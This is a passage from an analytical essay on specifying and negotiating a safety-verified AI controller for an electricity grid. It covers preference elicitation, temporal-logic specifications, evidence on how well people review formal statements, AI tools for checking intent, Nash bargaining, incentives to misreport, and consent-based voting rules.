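The direct remedy for unstable answers is to repeat the difficult questions, as Boerstler and colleagues recommend for grave decisions. If someone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 98 per cent. In practice people remember their earlier answers, so the gain will be smaller.

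Three rounds triple the time participants spend on those questions, which adds little expense, but the gaps between rounds cost more. Two weeks of retesting would cost the grid about £7.7 million if nothing else was delaying the start, so it makes sense to begin retesting while the modellers are still working. Repeating the questions also won't help someone who is truly indifferent. In that case, it is more honest to record a range of acceptable trade-offs than to keep asking until they give a number.

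Repetition also makes people drop out. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the larger kidney study answered every question. At that rate, a project that needed 30 complete sets of answers would have to recruit about 85 people. Those who stay may have more free time than those who leave, so the results could underrepresent carers and shift workers. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may cause "participation fatigue". The grid's households would give their time long before they saw any benefit.

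### How much effort is enough

Software and aerospace projects have long had to decide how much effort to put into finding out what people want. Some of the most quoted figures come from Hofmann and Lehner (2001), *Requirements engineering as a success factor in software projects*, which studied 15 projects in banking and telecommunications. Modern Analyst's *The Business Value of Better Requirements* summarises the study as finding that the average project devoted 15.7 per cent of its effort to requirements, and the most successful projects devoted 28 per cent of their resources. These figures include documenting, checking and managing requirements as well as eliciting them, and the 28 per cent figure must come from only a few projects.

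Modern Analyst cites a European survey in which the fastest teams spent 17 per cent of their schedule on requirements, against 9 per cent for the others. Part of that gap could arise because the fastest teams finished sooner, which makes the same amount of requirements work a larger share of the schedule. For example, two teams that each spend six weeks on requirements will show almost exactly those percentages if one finishes in 35 weeks and the other in 67. The requirements work may not have helped the fast team finish sooner.

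The best-known argument for spending early comes from NASA. In 1992 Werner Gruhl of its Comptroller's Office plotted the eventual overruns of 32 programmes against the share of estimated cost each had spent on definition. According to ArgonDigital's *Identifying Common Requirements Risks*, the programmes dated from the 1970s and 1980s, and all of them went over budget. Those that spent more on definition tended to overrun less. The trend line accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in overruns (according to a University of Bristol lecture), which is a large share for such varied programmes.

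ArgonDigital's *Managing Requirements* reports that Gruhl put much of the blame for overruns on poor definition. He may have been right, but the chart can't establish it because nobody randomly assigned programmes to spend more or less on definition. Managers under political pressure to hurry might skimp on definition and also make expensive mistakes for other reasons, while a good manager might insist on early planning and also control costs well later.

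Measuring overruns against an estimate can also mislead. Suppose two controllers each end up costing £30 million. One team estimates £18 million after a month and overruns by 67 per cent. The other spends six months on definition, estimates £25 million and overruns by 20 per cent. The second project looks far better on NASA's chart, although it saved no money. A more accurate estimate is still useful because it lets people cancel a bad project in time, but that is a different benefit from a cheaper system.

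The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) found that earlier studies had put average cost growth at between 23 and 77 per cent, depending on the missions and the starting estimate. It reports no discernible correlation between cost performance and the share of funds spent before the critical design review, when engineers check that a design is ready to build. It does report a possible link between lower cost growth and completing substantial work before that review. If that link is real, the grid's managers should care more about whether the parties have settled what counts as a harm than about how many workshops they have paid for.

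Other evidence is just as mixed. Honourcode's *Value of SE* (2013), a consultancy's presentation on systems engineering, puts the median spending on requirements at 0.8 per cent of a programme's cost and the best level at 2 per cent. Both figures are far below Hofmann and Lehner's, probably because they cover a narrower set of activities and are shares of an entire programme's cost, including hardware. *Field study on requirements engineering* tested the hypothesis that more effort on requirements would mean fewer change requests and failures, but its results did not confirm this. Better data may be slow to arrive because studies of this kind take much effort, as Jarzębowicz and Poniatowska (2020) point out in *Exploring Impact of Requirements Engineering on Other IT Project Areas*.

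For the grid, the exact percentage matters much less than delay. If the controller costs £20 million to build, going from 15.7 to 28 per cent adds about £2.5 million, which is less than five days of the benefit. ArgonDigital's *Developing Requirements for Constellation's Next Generation Space Suit* recounts how NASA gave the team behind a new space suit three months in 2007 to write and fix its requirements. Three months on the critical path would cost the grid £50 million, and the work might take longer because, unlike the space-suit team, the grid has to consult households. More interviewers, evening sessions and decent compensation for participants are therefore worth paying for, even if they save only a week.

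## Writing wishes as formal statements and checking that they say what people meant

Suppose elicitation has produced the hospitals' main wish, "hospitals must not lose power." Nobody in the region would object to it, but a proof checker can't use it yet. Somebody has to decide what counts as losing power, over what period, how unlikely a loss must be, and compared with what.

### One wish, step by step

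The event comes first. Supply dips briefly whenever a power line trips, and no controller can prevent every dip. Suppose the hospitals decide that a shortfall matters once it has lasted 15 seconds. Write s for the power a hospital receives and d for the power it needs. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, has two symbols that do most of the work here. G ("globally") means that something holds at every moment of an interval, and F ("finally") means that it holds at some moment. With a time window of one year, hospital h loses power if:

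L(h) = F[0, 1 year] G[0, 15 seconds] (s(h) < d(h))

The formula means that at some moment during the year, a shortfall begins and lasts at least 15 seconds. If the two letters are swapped so that G comes first, it means that throughout the year, the next shortfall is never more than 15 seconds away.

The next step is to set a probability limit, because no grid operator can promise that something will never happen. "Must not" therefore becomes "must not with more than a small probability". HASH does the same with its rules for vaccine shipments in a Safeguarded AI notebook from the research lab Ink & Switch. Its controller must "never" deliver a batch that has failed its quality assessment, where "never" means with at most a small probability ε. Suppose the hospitals accept a chance of one in 10,000 a year.

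The last step is the comparison with doing nothing, which for the grid means present operation. The full statement is:

Pr over ω [ there is a hospital h such that L(h) if the controller runs, and not L(h) under present operation ] ≤ 10⁻⁴

As in Dalrymple's specimen, ω is whatever the world model leaves to chance, and it is the same in both worlds.

This specification is less strict than it looks. A supply that fails for 14 seconds, returns for one and fails again, all day long, never counts as a loss of power, though any hospital engineer would call it a blackout. The comparison with present operation also treats the year as a whole. If present operation would have interrupted a hospital's supply for 20 seconds in March, the controller can black out the same hospital for a week in January without this counting against the limit, because the hospital loses power that year in either case.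 The limit also applies only to added risk. If a hospital now has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in a given year, the controller may raise it to 5.01 per cent, which would surprise a hospital manager who thought the total risk was 0.01 per cent.

A drafter can fix all of these problems, for example by counting the total seconds of shortfall in any hour and adding an absolute limit, but each fix makes the formula longer.

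The most serious ambiguity is in s(h), because the original sentence doesn't say where to measure the power. If it is measured at the hospital's grid connection, the controller has to keep that connection live, and the operator must pay for reserve capacity to do so. If it is measured at the sockets on the wards, the hospital's own diesel generators can also supply it. As long as they start within ten seconds, the controller may cut hospitals off from the grid during a January shortage. An algorithm that searches for low-cost policies could easily find this one, because it needs less reserve. Households would pay less, but patients would depend on generators with no backup. Either controller could come with a valid proof that hospitals do not lose power, under its own reading of s(h).

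### Where formal projects spent their effort

Few projects have published how much of their effort went into specification. One that did is Tokeneer, a system that checks smartcards and fingerprints before letting people into a secure room. *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes how the British firm Praxis rebuilt part of it for the US National Security Agency. Three people, working part-time over a year, spent 260 person-days on it. Requirements took 26 of those days, the formal specification 31, design 39, and writing and proving the core code 75. The rest went on management, testing and supporting software.

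Requirements and specification took 57 person-days, or 22 per cent of the total. This work produced about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on set theory, with an English commentary. Independent testers found no defects in the core software, and AdaCore later counted four since delivery, in nearly 10,000 lines of code.

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, reported a more lopsided split. They wrote its top-level specification in about four person-months, while the proof took about 11 person-years, plus another nine for general tools and methods. Leaving out those tools and methods, specification was only 3 per cent of the work. That figure is too low because some of the specification work was counted as proof. The first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in the specification, and roughly half the changes at that stage came from bugs in the design or algorithms.

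Both teams knew fairly well what their software was for, and neither had to reconcile the interests of hospitals and bill-payers, so their figures are probably a lower bound for the grid. Even so, at £1,000 a day, Tokeneer's 57 days of staff time would cost £57,000, which the grid controller would earn back in about two and a half hours.

Tokeneer's customer also had to check that the specification was right. It paired a few people who knew the subject with one person fluent in Z, and they held one productive session by phone between Maryland and New Mexico. Barnes and colleagues say that people can learn to read Z adequately in a few days with good instruction. That may be true, but a stakeholder also has to notice what a formula permits.

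### Whether people can tell what a formula permits

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, the notation used for L(h) above. Its 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, with a specification for how the blue team could move. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether no plan could meet it or some permitted plan would lose. Each person judged 30 cases, and the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

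They were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved them all without reading them would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about the valid ones, but they also usually approved those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A hospital manager could likewise picture one winter evening when the rule works and check no further.

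People familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Translating the symbols into English made no detectable difference, although participants preferred it. In a follow-up at the same laboratory, some of the 55 participants had to construct example moves before they answered, and software told some of them whether their examples obeyed the specification. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The groups that built examples took about twice as long as the control group and did not do detectably better. Participants had only a single session, however, and a proper course might help more.

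These participants were mostly newcomers playing an unfamiliar game, but programmers also missed many errors when judging statements about code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. They read short functions along with AI-written assertions, which are statements that should be true of a function's output. They judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions correctly but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident in both cases. For a function that returned the elements two lists share, 92 per cent of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10 per cent spotted the error in the incorrect one. Neither programming experience nor practice at writing assertions predicted who would do well.

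### Dalrymple's reply to the objection

One objection in the discussion under Dalrymple's 2022 proposal is that people judge formal statements badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long, so it might be better to rely directly on people's informal judgement of plans. The experiments suggest that people misjudge even one-line statements.

Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is buggy and inconsistent too. The kidney-allocation experiments support this, since people often contradicted themselves on difficult cases. He also pointed out that laws, which formally define what counts as definitely bad, seem to have done a great deal of good. He hoped that the right concepts would make the formal statements surprisingly compact, that people could review them as they review code, and that AI assistants would help people understand them.

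There is little evidence so far that compactness helps. Siu and colleagues found that length and nesting had no significant effect on accuracy, although all their specifications were fairly short. A good concept such as "hospital without power" can still help, because people can reason about it using what they know about hospitals. But when a statement is short, the difficult choices are in its definitions, as with s(h), and somebody has to read those too.

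Code review has a better record. If three reviewers each catch 49 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 13 per cent. But people tend to overlook the same errors. Three reviewers would have a 73 per cent chance of all missing the error that only 10 per cent of programmers spotted.

Careful reviewers can do much better than survey participants who spend two minutes on a question. People reviewed the 300 test problems in *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on teaching AI to write specifications, and caught 12 of the 14 specification errors the project found. For nine of those 12, the team had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. The reviewers missed the other two errors, which were found only during attempts at a proof. That is a good result for human review, although nobody knows how many errors escaped both methods.

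Dalrymple warned that reading an AI assistant's output can't replace understanding the formal statement, because language models' output is often untrue. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that the warning still matters. Plain-English explanations did not help the programmers in their study overall. Incomplete explanations made them less accurate than exact ones did, and more confident than no explanation did.

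### Tools for checking intent

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that translating what people want into checkable specifications is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Only the user knows which is meant, so no automatic test can fully determine whether a specification is right.

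Software can still find many mistakes. Lahiri recommends testing whether a specification is sound, meaning that it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning that it rejects incorrect behaviour. For the grid, a tester could check that the specification accepts records of days that the hospitals considered acceptable, then alter those records so that a ward loses power and check that it rejects them. An altered record in which the power returned for one second in every 15 would expose the flaw in L(h). Lahiri describes a specification for finding shared elements that expert reviewers had rated as strong, but automated tests showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

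TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. Although the study was small and used short benchmark problems, the improvement was large.

The same approach would suit the hospitals. Software could compare two candidate controllers, find the January evening when one of them switches a hospital to diesel, and show it to a hospital manager, who could say whether that is acceptable without reading a formula. Building examples may have helped so little in the follow-up to Siu's experiment because the hard part is thinking of the revealing case, and participants had to do that themselves.

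Similar tools exist for temporal logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates example behaviours for a formula so that users can see where it differs from what they meant. Its developers found it useful even for people trained in logic. In the method from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person only labels example sequences and answers questions in ordinary language, and software works out the formula.

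AI can also check a formal statement by translating it back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model did this without seeing the original request, and a second model compared the English version with the request. The average of the method's success rates on faithful and defective statements was 88 to 93 per cent across four formal languages, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model that saw both texts.

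Most of the two-step method's improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the formal language Lean, it caught 88 per cent of defective statements, while a single model with the same list of hints caught 96 per cent. Missing a defect in a hospital's specification is much worse than raising a false alarm, so the two-step method might be the wrong choice there, despite its better average. The tests used textbook programs and competition mathematics, and researchers had planted most of the defects.

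Rules about real organisations are messier. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that AI had written from food-safety regulations. Of their 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems. Even so, 91.7 per cent of their ratings for time savings were in the top two categories, according to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026). Both findings make sense if AI does most of the writing and people correct it. Regulations are fairly carefully worded, so specifications written from a household's remarks in an interview would probably need more correction.

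Safeguarded AI is funding tools of this kind. HASH leads the work and has developed Petrinaut, an open-source library for modelling systems as Petri nets. These are diagrams in which tokens, such as batches of vaccine, move between places, such as a warehouse and a lorry. Users can run the model to see where the batches end up under a given policy. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann also calls for authoring tools that let people move between informal wishes and formal statements, and auditing tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

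The emphasis on counterexamples fits the evidence well. Before relying on such a tool, the grid's managers should plant errors in a specification and count how many the hospital staff find with and without it. Asking staff whether they like the tool would be easier but much less informative. The 17 graduate students in *SpecSyn* (2026) rated its AI-written specifications highly, but the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study felt confident about wrong assertions.

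### What remains when proof is cheap

Proofs used to take the most work, but AI is quickly changing that. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software and proved properties of it at the German company secunet. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp roughly estimates the overall saving at 20 to 40 times, based on a single comparison.

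Writing some specifications has become cheap too. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates them for existing code at an average cost of about 62 cents, whereas specifying and verifying one parser by hand had taken five months. But SpecAgent works from the program, so its specifications can describe what the code does even when that isn't what people want. The grid's stakeholders have to agree on a specification before the controller exists.

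If AI had cut Tokeneer's 75 days of coding and proof by a factor of 20, fewer than four would have remained. The 57 days of requirements and specification would then have made up 94 per cent of the combined effort, up from 43 per cent. AI would shorten those 57 days too, mainly by producing drafts, but people would still have to decide whether the drafts were right.

This remaining work is hard to delegate. A proof checker can verify a proof once for everyone, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) emphasises that it can't detect a mistake in the statement being proved. Each party, including the hospitals, has to check the specification itself because no one else knows what that party meant.

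In one program from Philipp's project, an AI agent swapped two fields in the recipe for an encryption key. Every proof still passed, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The error appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an established program that follows the same published standard. A grid specification can't be checked this way, because there is no published standard for what households want from a grid and no second grid to test it on.

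The checking could still be fairly quick. Suppose the specification has 100 rules, and each party judges 20 cases per rule at two minutes a case. That comes to about 67 hours per party, or nearly two working weeks. If the parties work at the same time and nothing else is delaying the controller, the delay costs about £7.7 million.

Faster proofs can also improve the checking. When a proof took years, no team could spend that long on a draft specification. Now the developers could build and verify a controller for each draft, show the hospitals what it would do on the worst days of the year, and revise the draft before anyone votes on deployment. Proof attempts exposed errors in both seL4 and *AuXSpec*, and the diesel generators would probably come up in the first session if the developers simulated a January shortage.

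## Bargaining over trade-offs and approving the result

A finished specification rules out controllers that nobody should accept, but it usually permits many others, and the parties will disagree about which is best. One controller might hold little reserve and often turn down household heating. Another might hold so much reserve that a January shortage hardly affects the hospitals. Both could come with a valid proof, so the bargaining solver needs a rule for choosing between them.

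### Multiplying the gains

The best-known rule is the one that Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). For each policy, take each party's gain over the disagreement point, which for the grid is present operation. Multiply the gains together, and choose the policy with the largest product:

maximise (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)

Here uᵢ(x) is what policy x is worth to party i, and dᵢ is what that party gets without an agreement. A policy is excluded if it leaves any party worse off than no agreement would.

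Suppose three policies survive the checks. A holds little reserve and turns down heating often, C holds the most reserve, and B is in between. Their gains over present operation are:

| Policy | Operator | Households | Hospitals | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 40 |

Adding the gains would select A, which greatly benefits the operator but does little for anyone else. Multiplying them selects B, because moving from A to B halves the operator's gain but doubles the households' and triples the hospitals', so the product triples.

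Multiplying also avoids an argument about units. If the hospitals scored everything out of 50 instead of 5, their gains would be 10, 30 and 50, and C would have the largest sum. Every product would rise tenfold, so B would still come first.

Nash started from conditions that a fair bargain between two people should meet, rather than from the product. There should be no other outcome that both would prefer. Two people in identical positions should gain equally. The bargain should stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if either person's gains are measured in different units.

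Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to pick the outcome with the largest product of gains. With two people, each person's units can be chosen so that this outcome gives each of them a gain of 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise (1, 1), would have a product above 1. All the outcomes therefore fit inside a symmetrical region whose best equal split is (1, 1). That split is the fair bargain for the region, and it remains so when the unavailable outcomes are removed. The argument extends to three or more parties.

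The condition about striking out options is the most debatable. The operator might say that giving up a gain of 10 under A is a big concession and should be taken into account. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that does this by comparing each party's gain with its best possible gain. Under B, the operator gets half of its best possible gain, and the others get more than half of theirs. Under A or C, some party gets only a fifth, so this rule also picks B.

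*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers another approach, maximising total welfare subject to limits on harm to individuals or groups. For the grid, this might mean choosing the policy with the largest sum among those that give every party at least 2. This rule also selects B, so the choice of rule hardly matters with these figures. The grid's managers could apply several rules and agree beforehand to use the product to decide if the results differ.

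Dalrymple's 2022 proposal lets the solver randomise, using a public source of random numbers that anyone can check. The highest product here comes from a lottery with an 11-in-12 chance of B and a 1-in-12 chance of C. This only raises the product from 60 to about 60.2, so the lottery would be hard to justify to a hospital.

Payments between the parties could make a bigger difference. If a unit is worth the same sum to everyone, the parties could adopt A, which has the largest total, and the operator could pay the households and the hospitals the equivalent of 2⅓ units each. The operator would keep 5⅓, the households would have 4⅓ and the hospitals 3⅓, so everyone would do better than under B. Some people will object to a hospital taking money in return for a greater risk to patients, so the parties should settle whether to allow this before the bargaining starts, when they decide what is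 open to negotiation.

### What people still have to agree on

Once the solver has the numbers it needs, a laptop could compare a million policies in about a second. Finding good policies to compare takes longer, and ARIA's October 2024 call lists as an open problem how to find, in a reasonable number of iterations, the policy that implements a bargain.

The numbers come from people, and a ranking of the policies isn't enough, because the product depends on how strongly each party prefers one policy to another. Nash relied on a theory that measures this with gambles. For example, an interviewer could ask the hospitals whether they would rather have B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. With the figures above, they would be indifferent, because B's value of 3 is the average of 1 and 5. Many people find such questions strange, and the kidney studies suggest that their answers will vary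 from day to day when the options are close.

The weights can also change the result. If home dialysis patients joined as a fourth party with the same gains as the hospitals, C would beat B by 200 to 180.

The disagreement point is hard to settle because it is a forecast. The parties are comparing the controller with several more years without it, not just with present operation. Over that time, car chargers may strain the grid, or the operator may upgrade its control room anyway, so the parties can disagree in good faith about what the fallback would be.

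Different forecasts also complicate the idea of a Pareto-optimal policy, one that cannot be changed to benefit one party without harming another. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that when two players with different beliefs build a machine to act for both of them, a Pareto-optimal policy gives increasing priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If the operator expects a severe shortage every twenty years and the hospitals expect one every five, each might gladly accept a controller that favours whoever turns out to be right, because each expects to be right. But a hospital whose forecast turns out to be worse gets less protection, which its patients may not think they agreed to. It would be safer to include both forecasts in the world model's range.

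### Why exaggeration pays

Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. A real solver has to rely on what the parties report.

Suppose the hospitals falsely claim that without a deal they would get new batteries from the government, which would raise their fallback by 2. The solver subtracts 2 from the hospitals' gain from each option, so A now appears to leave them worse off than no agreement and drops out. B's product falls to 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 and C's to 2 × 4 × 3 = 24, so the solver selects C. The hospitals' true gain rises from 3 to 5, and the operator's falls from 5 to 2.

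The operator can also gain by exaggerating. If it overstates its fallback by 6 while the hospitals tell the truth, only A remains acceptable, and the operator's gain doubles from 5 to 10. If both exaggerate, the hospitals' figures rule out A, and the operator's rule out B and C. The solver then finds no possible agreement, and the region forgoes £200 million a year, even though any of the three policies would have made everyone better off.

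Some exaggeration is harmless. The hospitals have to overstate their fallback by more than 1⅔ units before C overtakes B. The managers can decide what to audit by calculating how far each reported figure would have to move to change the result. In the example, B should have won if the hospitals' claim is too high by just over a third of a unit, so the managers have good reason to ask for the letter promising the batteries.

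Auditing works best for facts, which can be checked against the operator's accounts or the grid's records of power cuts. It is much harder to check how strongly the hospitals prefer a safer supply, and they could change the result just as effectively by exaggerating that preference. If they say B is worth only 1.9 to them and leave their other figures unchanged, B's product falls to 38 and C wins with 40.

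### Why private information costs deals

No bargaining rule can fully solve this problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one of the simplest possible bargains, in which one person might sell a single object to another. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both. They proved that no procedure can meet three conditions at once without an outside subsidy: honesty is each person's best strategy, neither expects to lose by taking part, and a sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

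In one of their examples, put in pounds, a buyer and a seller each value an object at anything from £0 to £100, with every amount equally likely. Both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the object at £40 does best to ask for about £52, and a buyer who values it at £60 does best to offer about £48. They don't trade, although £50 would have suited them both. A sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25, so about 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail. The failed sales are the less valuable ones, and account for about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

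No other voluntary, unsubsidised procedure would do better on average in this example. An outsider could pay the two parties to take part in a procedure that rewards honesty, but the payment would have to be at least as large as the entire expected gain from trade.

The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure, so it still applies when the solver's rule is fixed in advance. For any procedure, somebody could design a machine that asks both people for confidential reports, works out what each would have done under that procedure, and delivers the same outcome. A bargaining solver is already such a machine. Fixing its rule in advance saves the parties from arguing about the rule, but they still have reasons to distort their reports.

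The grid may not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. Good records leave less information private. If everyone knows that B would benefit all three parties, they can adopt it without asking for anyone's figures, although they may still fight over whether to have A or C instead. A simple rule sometimes works when there are only a few possible values. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing misses no beneficial trade.

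Participation also has to be voluntary. If a regulator could impose the result, it could use an efficient procedure that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already devised. The procedure needs no subsidy but can leave some people expecting to lose. Dropping the assumption of voluntary participation would be a serious loss for a system whose legitimacy rests on consent.

The original theorem also assumes that an extra pound is worth the same to people however much they have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops that assumption and finds that efficient trade is generally possible if people's preferences don't depend too heavily on their private information. But the grid has three parties and a shared reserve, which is more like a public good than an object for sale, and Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin had found a similar conflict between efficiency and voluntary participation for public goods.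 The grid's parties probably can't count on avoiding that conflict, but the 16 per cent loss isn't a forecast of how much they would lose.

A regulator could also fix the price, such as the compensation for each hour of reduced heating. Households would only have to say yes or no, and exaggerating wouldn't get them more money. But some worthwhile deals would fail at that price. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss is at most half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) found that the impossibility returns when there are several units or several types of goods. The grid has both, since an hour of heating in January is a different good from an hour in May.

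### Why private information costs time

In a 1982 model by Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers, and both lose out by waiting. If they know each other's preferences, they agree immediately, because both can work out how the bargaining would end.

When bargainers don't know each other's preferences, one of them can show by waiting that it has little to gain from a deal. The economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson used this idea to explain strikes. A very profitable firm loses a lot from each day of a strike, so it settles early. A firm that can't afford the wage claim holds out until the union believes it. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* studies the case where neither side knows how much the other stands to gain. The side that expects a large gain is more impatient and concedes earlier. The two sides trade whenever a trade would benefit both, but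 only after a costly delay.

In the grid case, suppose the operator tells the hospitals that the controller is worth only £12 million a year to it, so it can't afford much reserve. It could say this even if it were false. But waiting costs the operator £1 million a month if the claim is true, and more than £8 million a month if the real figure is £100 million a year. After three months of silence, the hospitals therefore have some reason to believe the operator. By then the region has lost £50 million, most of which would have gone to the negotiating parties.

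A solver would end the exchange of offers, which could save a lot of time, but the parties can still stall over its inputs. The hospitals could delay their figures, dispute the forecast of present operation, or ask for another study. A deadline would help, especially if an independent estimate replaces any figure that a party fails to supply, because holding out would then achieve little. The parties would first have to agree on who makes the estimate.

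These models explain why sensible people might take a long time to agree, but they don't help predict how long. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, nobody had extended Rubinstein's unique prediction to people with private information without unrealistic or ad hoc assumptions. The same situation can be consistent with a short delay, a long one or none. Records of real negotiations are a better guide to how many months agreement will take.

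### Asking people what they could accept

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes disagreement over how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable. It suggests managing the disagreement in ways people accept, as many institutions do by voting.

Safeguarded AI has funded related work through Markus Brill's project. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for deciding which options a society consents to. One example is an autonomous energy grid, whose operators must decide which actions it may take without human approval. The rules produce a set of acceptable options, which could include every option or none. A person or a bargaining solver then chooses from that set.

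The simplest rule is an approval threshold. Each person says yes or no to each policy, and a policy passes if a large enough share says yes. The rule is easy to explain, and ten policies require only ten answers from each person. But it counts a mild objection the same as a strong one, and with a threshold of 50 per cent, a minority cannot block a policy alone.

The disapproval veto core gives minorities some protection. As well as saying yes or no, people rank the policies, which takes at most 25 comparisons for ten of them. A group of s people out of n can block a policy if none of them approves of it and:

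share of all policies that every member of the group prefers to it > 1 − s/n

For instance, with 100 voters and ten policies, 25 people can block a policy if they all disapprove of it and agree that at least eight of the others are better. So a quarter of the voters can block roughly the worst quarter of the options, if they agree on which those are. The weakness is that scattered opposition doesn't count, so a policy may well pass even if 90 people dislike it, when they have different reasons and rank it in different places.

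Dong and colleagues recommend the approval-weighted veto core. It uses the same answers but replaces n with the number of people who approve of the policy, so unpopular policies are easier to block. The 25 objectors need to agree on seven better policies if the other 75 people all approve, but six if only 50 approve. A policy needs the approval of at least half the voters to pass, because opponents who outnumber its supporters can block it together.

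The researchers tested these rules on five datasets covering political elections, AI answers to ethical prompts, kidney allocation, dilemmas for self-driving cars and simulated votes. The original veto core passed options that fewer than half the voters approved of in 52 of 319 cases about AI answers, and in every election, kidney and self-driving case. In a typical election, only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular option that passed. A simple majority threshold excluded options without majority approval, but it passed options that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases.

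The approval-weighted version made neither mistake and passed about as many options as the majority threshold did. The researchers had already proved that it can't make these mistakes, so the new finding from the experiments is that the simpler rules often fail on realistic preferences. The evidence is weaker for the kidney and self-driving cases, where the researchers inferred people's approvals from models of their preferences.

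All the rules that lacked an additional test often passed options that some voters rejected, even when everyone approved of other options. The test compares options in pairs and, if any have unanimous approval, keeps only those. It sometimes narrowed a hundred kidney recipients to about one.

Consent rules require less information from people than the Nash solution does, since nobody has to say how much they prefer one policy to another. But they may not select a single policy. In the grid example, policies A, B and C are all better than present operation for every party. If the parties approve anything better than what they have now, all three pass, and somebody still has to choose among them.

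These rules also protect very small groups poorly. Under the original veto core with ten policies, a group needs more than a tenth of the voters to block even its worst option. Home ventilator patients, at one in 5,000, could not block any of them. If they vote in the same pool as everyone else, their protection has to come from a hard limit in the specification.

The outcome also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds ten policies that are even worse for the 25 objectors. The two policies the objectors could have blocked are no longer near the bottom of their ranking, so both now pass. The parties should therefore agree on how policies get onto the list before anybody votes.

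Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful. But the hospitals might disapprove of B and rank it last, even though they could accept it, in the hope of getting C. If they also give the solver their true gains, software could easily detect the contradiction, which is a reason to collect both kinds of answer.

### The vote on deployment

In the final weighted majority vote, stakeholders decide only whether to approve the policy that the solver selected. The reports they read beforehand also cover the status quo, so they compare the controller with that rather than with a perfect grid.

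A good report would show more than averages. ARIA's 2024 call suggests societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. If the controller made short local power cuts slightly more common and regional blackouts much rarer, an average would hide the change, but two curves on one chart would show it. The hospitals and households could reasonably react to that change differently.

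Approval by weighted majority fits poorly with the Nash solution, which never selects a policy that makes a party worse off according to the solver's figures. With equal weights, the operator and the households can approve a policy that the hospitals oppose, even if the hospitals have just discovered that the solver used the wrong figures for their generators.

Giving every party a veto would fix that but create another problem. Suppose the agreement covers the next five years, and a veto delays it by one year. B is worth 3 a year to the hospitals, or 15 in total. If they veto it and get C the next time, they gain 5 a year for four years, or 20. If they end up with B again, they get 12. The hospitals therefore benefit on average from a veto if they think the chance of getting C is better than three in eight, even though the veto costs the region £200 million. Under majority rule, they would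 need an ally to block B. The households gain equally from B and C and would lose a year's benefit by waiting, so they would probably vote for B.

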